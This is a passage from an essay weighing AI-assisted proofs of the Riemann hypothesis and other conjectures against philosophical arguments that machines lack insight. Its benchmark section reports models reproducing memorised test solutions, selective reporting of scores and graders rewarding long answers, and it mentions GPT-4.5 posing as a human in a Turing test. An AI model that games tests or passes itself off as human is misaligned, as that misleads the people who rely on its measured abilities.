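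The first ground depends on human judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement. The fourth addresses Aaronson's worry that Lean's kernel has had bugs that let it accept proofs of 0 = 1. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no one had added an extra assumption. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

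Two months earlier, Claude had translated Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Claude had a finished human proof to follow for that task, but not for the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different argument for the hypothesis, but he says it is far from ready.

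Hardly anyone expected the result so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent.

### Gödel's theorem and the need for insight

Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems such as Lean. If Lean is consistent, there are true statements about whole numbers that cannot be proved in it. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit which provable statements a machine can prove, so the new proof doesn't contradict it.

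A computer could always have found the proof in principle, by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one. In practice this is hopeless, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 10¹⁴⁸ texts of just 100 symbols. Something has to pick out the promising ideas, and Penrose thinks mathematicians do this with an understanding no computer can have. But Claude runs on ordinary computers, so whatever guided its share of the search was computable.

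The result also settles whether the standard axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis are consistent, which was Koellner's example of a system that nobody knew to be consistent. Lucas and Penrose rely on people's ability to see whether a system is consistent, but here people got the answer with a computer's help.

Someone who agrees with Penrose could reply that Alpöge supplied the insight. He clearly supplied some, so this proof alone doesn't show that a machine could have found it without him. Other results involved much less guidance. According to Alberto, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture working alone, and Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that it had found the counterexample by brute force. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the 1970s. The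 permanent is a number calculated from an n × n table, and the conjecture is that no formula-like recipe of additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that any such recipe needs at least roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)) steps, which eventually exceeds every power of n. To prove this, the machine had to rule out every possible recipe, including ones nobody has thought of.

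Another reply is that the models learned from centuries of human proofs, so they may be reusing patterns that non-computable insight first produced. That could be true, but if a computer can learn those patterns and extend them to problems no one had been able to solve, engineers don't need to build the insight into it.

Machines' achievements do not affect Penrose's argument about an idealised mathematician, because it concerns what such a person could establish in principle. But experience no longer supports his view as it once did. When he wrote, computers had never solved a famous problem by anything that looked like insight, so it was reasonable to suspect that they lacked something essential. The mathematician Yates (2026) now writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

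### Proofs without understanding

Some mathematicians and philosophers accept that the proofs are correct but deny that they achieve what mathematics is for. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable among mathematicians, and a source of insight. So far the Riemann proof does little of this. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean code for thirteen steps.

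This is a real loss for mathematicians and a good reason to keep working on the proof. But as an objection to engineered intelligence, it has the same weakness as Searle's, because it doesn't imply that machines will get anything wrong. Machines, like people, can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) comes closer to naming an ability that machines lack. He calls theorems the "residue" of mathematics and says its product is human understanding. He thinks the constructive half of the work is deciding which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names, and he wrote in August that no system yet did this. But he doesn't call it impossible. He says that nothing known prevents a system from proposing its own definitions and that he "would not bet against scale".

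Machines can already invent new mathematical objects when a proof needs them. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the proof horribly written but said in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Mathematicians may need decades to find out whether such an invention is worth building a field on.

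### The dispute over benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith think that standard tests of AI greatly exaggerate its abilities. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top models scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions without searching for them. The problems and solutions were public, so the models had probably seen them in training. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that isn't public, leading models at first scored only about 23 percent. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that these scores were lower partly because the newer problems are longer and harder.

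They also cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had kept failing, 59.4 percent of which had serious flaws. This evidence partly weakens their case, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is.

They argue more generally that a measure stops being reliable when people aim for it. Companies have privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Models that grade other models tend to give long answers higher scores. A high score may therefore reflect a company's skill at raising scores rather than its model's ability.

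None of this applies to the proof of an open problem, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and a proof's length or confident tone doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it. Selective reporting is still possible, and Collas asks how many attempts went into the ten open problems that OpenAI solved in August for roughly $2,000 of computing. Many failures would mean that the system is less reliable and more expensive than it seems, but wouldn't make the ten solutions wrong.

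The proofs do refute one prediction as Landgrebe and Smith word it. They expect tests with fresh material to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes, so a new proof is such a sequence.

Landgrebe and Smith's main distinction, between what they call logic systems and complex systems, still holds. Mathematics has fixed rules, so it is a logic system, whereas a conversation or a hospital is a complex system. Success with logic systems doesn't guarantee success with complex ones. Williams, who has no theory about complexity, also thinks mathematical skill may not carry over, and imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Testing Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore requires evidence from outside mathematics.

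### Diagnosis, programming and conversation

Larson's claim is about abduction, or reasoning from a fact to an explanation of it. Someone who sees a wet street may suppose that it has rained, but if the next street is dry, a burst pipe is more likely. Larson argues that deduction can't produce such guesses, because it only draws out what the premises already contain, and that induction can't either, because it only generalises from past cases. He regards machine learning as a form of induction. He says that nobody knows how to build a machine that reasons to explanations and that more data won't help, but he doesn't say that such a machine is impossible.

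Medical diagnosis requires reasoning about which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) describes a study in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, did this for simulated versions of hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It diagnosed 85.5 percent of the cases correctly, while physicians working without reference materials diagnosed roughly 20 percent correctly.

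Doctors would normally look things up or consult a specialist about such cases, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Simulated patients are also easier to diagnose than real ones, who forget things and contradict themselves. Even if the system only matches new cases to patterns in its training data, as Larson could say, that is enough to find explanations that doctors miss, which he thought pattern matching could not do.

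Landgrebe and Smith would ask whether the models' training data included the journal's cases, since the journal publishes them. They accept that tests made from material newer than the training data partly solve this problem, and that models show measurable but more modest ability on tests that resist this contamination.

Their evidence about unfamiliar situations comes from programming. They say that AI-written code often ignores the design of the larger system and causes outages, but they also call AI very effective at programming if people review its output carefully. Companies also review code written by human programmers, so the need for review doesn't show that machines lack something only minds have.

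Landgrebe and Smith also say that models can't emulate the shifting contexts and intentions of a dialogue. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges hold two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. When the experimenters told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the person 73 percent of the time. A five-minute conversation is far too long for Block's lookup table, but Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about longer conversations, such as those in a friendship or a negotiation.

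They accept that "partial models" of complex systems are possible, and might instead say that all these successes are such models. They would then need to say in advance which tasks no partial model will ever manage. Otherwise they would be playing what Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls a "shell game", in which critics say that of course AI can do the latest thing and then name another it hasn't done yet.

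### AI that speeds up AI research

Designing better AI is the ability that matters most for a singularity. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, but it is harder to tell whether this makes the next generation improve faster.

Williams points out that solving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, so the proof may be an early sign of faster progress. But Williams adds that nobody knows for sure. To find out, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from those of bigger computers, better data and new human ideas. Even a large contribution might not last if, as Thorstad and Walsh expect, diminishing returns make each improvement harder than the one before.

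Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Penrose asked how anyone would know that a machine's computations were useful. In parts of AI research, a machine can check this by training a small model and measuring how well it predicts text. Choosing what to measure is harder, because a measure becomes less reliable once a machine is optimizing for it. That choice may be the part of the work that people keep doing longest.
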